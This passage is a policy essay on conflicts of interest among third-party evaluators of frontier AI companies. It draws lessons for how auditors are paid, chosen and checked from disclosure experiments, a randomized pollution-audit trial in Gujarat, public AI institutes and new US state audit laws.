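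Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers can build a reputation, when the people they advise can punish them, or when a professional norm puts clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to identify. The advisers in them often knew that their advice was wrong, whereas a doctor with a consulting contract usually believes in the drug. The article declares no conflict of interest, although Cain was defending his own earlier work. Readers can see this belief stake only because the article says whose experiments it is defending.

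AI safety has much of the ambiguity that worries Cain and Banker. If an evaluator calls a risk "very low" when "low" would be fairer, no one could prove that it was a lie. But the estimators in the experiments had only a number and a glimpse of a jar, while a reader of a good safety report has the methods and some of the data. The experiments are therefore a better guide to reports that consist mostly of a verdict than to reports that include this evidence.

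In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a later coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect. They suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. This doesn't carry over well to AI, because the clients in their experiment were the people who needed the truth, whereas AI evaluators compete for business from the companies they test.

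### Refusing money and limiting shares

An evaluator can also remove a financial tie rather than disclose it, as METR does by refusing money from AI companies. Its income then doesn't depend on those companies, though its access to unreleased models still does. Limits on employees' shares, such as Apollo's rule excluding anyone with a financial interest from an evaluation, address what an employee gains when a company's share price rises, but not the employee's salary or hopes of a job at the company.

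Accounting shows that a ban on owning shares can achieve little by itself. American rules had long barred auditors from owning shares in the companies they audited, but Arthur Andersen still failed to correct or expose Enron's overstated profits before the energy company went bankrupt in 2001. Cain's dissertation puts much of the blame for the accounting scandals of those years on firms that sold consulting to the companies they audited. By 2000, many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing. Accenture's evaluation partnership with Anthropic raises a similar problem.

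Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, go further than a limit on shares. They want auditors to disclose all financial relationships, and contracts to have standard terms so that a company can't shop around for a favourable auditor. People who moved between companies and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

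A cooling-off period would stop someone from judging a company in March and joining it in April. But applying one to people who move from companies to evaluators would be harder, because few people have the skills to audit a frontier developer and many of them have worked for one. If a group of 30 evaluators included ten recent company employees and barred them from evaluations for two years, it would lose a third of its evaluators for that time. A narrower rule could bar them only from evaluating their former employer.

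The proposal also includes an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. It could catch an auditor who was too lenient with everyone, which a ban on owning shares can't do. Yet Brundage and colleagues say AI companies should help pay for research on the quality of audits, so the original objection would also apply to the people checking the auditors. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo and other evaluators that would gain business if audits became standard. They may still be right, since people who have worked as evaluators know best where companies apply pressure.

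AEF-1, the voluntary evaluation standard, mainly covers the conditions under which evaluators work. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), it calls for enough access to question a model freely, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time. The evaluator must also control the scope and methods of the evaluation and how the results are presented. These requirements address less obvious ways a company can influence findings, such as allowing only four days for a test. Readers can use the standard to see that an evaluation fell short, but it assumes the evaluator already has access and can't make a company grant it.

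Adan and colleagues also classify support by who can withdraw it. They count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but free credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can stop them at will. This test is useful for in-kind support. A company that wanted its free tokens to count as independent could promise them irrevocably for three years, before it saw any results.

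### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Four economists have run a trial of these rules on polluting factories, though nobody has run one on AI companies. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. An audit team visited each plant in three seasons, measured its pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

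Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules otherwise looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Even the average price was below the cost of taking all the readings at most plants, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

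All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions entered the experiment, which ran in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left about half of them under the existing system and made four changes for the other 233:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
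3. They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to accuracy, as measured by the repeat readings.

A 20% chance of a check is a stronger deterrent than it sounds, because it applies to every visit. If an auditor invented the readings on ten visits, there would be an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that checkers repeated the readings from at least one of those visits.

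Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the checkers to a sample of plants under the old system to check ordinary audits. In 29% of cases, the auditor had falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less notice than a spotless result. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to file such a false report, a drop of 23 percentage points to about 6%.

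Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and the result held when the researchers compared each auditor's reports under the two systems. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing the auditors with more honest ones. This is encouraging for AI safety, where few other people are available.

Plants with the new audits also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, according to an independent survey about six months after the last audit. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

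The experiment can't show which of the four changes produced the results, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Assigning auditors at random meant that a plant could no longer dismiss its auditor to get a better report. The repeat readings made cheating riskier, and the higher fee gave auditors more to lose if the regulator struck them off. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the accuracy payments helped separately, but it comes from comparing the two years, not from random assignment. Testing every combination of the four changes would have split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, probably too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

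AI differs from factory smoke in ways that affect how well each part of the package would work. A second team can remeasure a chimney and show that the first reading was wrong, and it can rerun a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but no instrument gives the true probability of a catastrophe. Checks would therefore work best on the parts of an evaluation with a definite result. Random assignment also needs several qualified auditors for each job, and few groups can yet do what METR does inside Anthropic. A central pool doesn't have this problem, and AI companies could pay into it themselves, as long as none of them could stop the money going to its own auditor.

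### Public money

Governments can pay for evaluations out of taxes, as Britain does through its AI Security Institute. The institute is part of a government department, so an AI company can't cut its budget or take its business elsewhere. It picks its own staff and tests. But it tests unreleased models by agreement with the companies, which can refuse, so it still depends on them for access.

Ministers can also change what the institute studies. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. There may be good reasons for an institute to specialise. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. The agreement made the government a possible customer of a company whose models the institute tests, though it doesn't show that anyone softened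 a test.

Public institutes also don't all have the same control over testing. An institute can be independent of every AI company and still depend on a richer government to carry out its tests. Adan and colleagues studied three joint tests by an international network of government institutes, and in all three, the institutes that led also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents led by Singapore and Britain, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models.

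The Gujarat experiment also tested public inspectors. In a separate report (2013), Duflo and colleagues describe how they hired recently retired staff of the regulator to inspect half the plants more often, which raised the average from two inspections a year to four. The regulator cited those plants for more violations, but in the preliminary analysis their pollution did not fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues think this was because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. If they are right, a publicly funded AI institute that can publish a worrying result but can't delay a release may have little effect on companies, however independent it is.

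### Audits required by law

American states have begun to legislate on outside audits. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) summarise the laws and bills in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. An independent verification organisation is a licensed body of experts that would check whether an AI system meets set criteria.

| Measure | Must developers have an audit? | Official role in choosing auditors |
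|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Yes, large frontier developers every year from 2028 | Requires independent, qualified auditors |
| California SB 813 (law) | No | A state agency approves verification organisations |
| California AB 1405 (law) | No | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (law) | Pilot programme | The state selects up to five organisations and sets the standards |
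| FRONTIER AI Act (federal bill) | Yes, large frontier developers every six months | The Commerce Department would license organisations |

Illinois requires developers to undergo an audit for catastrophic risk. Unless regulators arrange otherwise, a developer will probably hire and pay the auditor itself, as companies do in most industries. The law stops a company from avoiding audits altogether, an important gain over the present system, but the company can still choose an auditor with a reputation for leniency.

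California does almost the reverse. Its Government Operations Agency will approve organisations that can demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, but no developer has to use one. Approval could keep out firms that are plainly unqualified or that belong to an AI company. A registry makes it possible to identify auditors and remove bad ones, but it doesn't change who chooses among the approved firms.

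Gujarat already required plants to be audited by certified auditors, yet 29% of the audits that the researchers checked contained a false report of compliance. AI auditors may behave better because they get more publicity and have better-known names to protect. But the Gujarat results are a reason to doubt that compulsory audits and approved auditors are enough while the company controls the auditor's appointment and fee. Connecticut's pilot is closer to the version of the experiment that succeeded, because the state selects the organisations.

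In September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and an external auditor, the Associated Press reported. The accord has no legal force, so it cannot compel a company to accept an auditor it did not choose or to keep paying one whose report it disliked. However, the public promise makes it more embarrassing for a company to have no auditor at all.

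### When the auditor's belief is the conflict

Kalkar and colleagues want a system in which the company under evaluation doesn't control the evaluator's pay. They discuss how to collect money, distribute it, select qualified organisations and pay them, without charging taxpayers. Their proposal is close to the central pool in Gujarat. They say much less about political and ideological conflicts, which they list among the subjects for further research. This suggests they consider financial conflicts easier to manage, and the evidence from Gujarat supports that view. A regulator can see who pays an auditor and change the source of the money, but has no comparable way to change the auditor's beliefs.

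One proposal would limit the influence of evaluators' beliefs by having lawmakers decide which systems need a check. Lawmakers would set criteria, such as how severe and reversible the possible harm is, and evaluators would only apply them. An evaluator who cared only about extinction could not then ignore a hiring program that discriminated against applicants. This limits evaluators' influence over which risks get attention, but they would still have to judge whether the evidence met the criteria, and lawmakers' own ideologies could shape the criteria.

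Kalkar and colleagues complain that current plans focus on frontier models and catastrophic risks, and want verification to cover everyday harms as well. Two of the organisations they work for, the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and Humane Intelligence, work in AI evaluation, so they have an interest in a wider market for it. The complaint fits Illinois's law, which requires audits only for catastrophic risk, but it fits Connecticut's less clearly, since that state can set its own risk standards.

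Random assignment, which worked well against financial conflicts, would do little about a belief that most auditors share. Suppose ten organisations qualify to audit frontier developers, and nine of them grew out of the same community and expect transformative AI soon. A random draw would pick one of the nine 90% of the time. If a regulator assigned two organisations to each company so that they could check each other, both would come from the nine in 80% of cases (9/10 × 8/9). The regulator could reserve one of the two places for an organisation from outside that community, but it would have to classify auditors by what they believe, and auditors would have a reason to misstate their beliefs.
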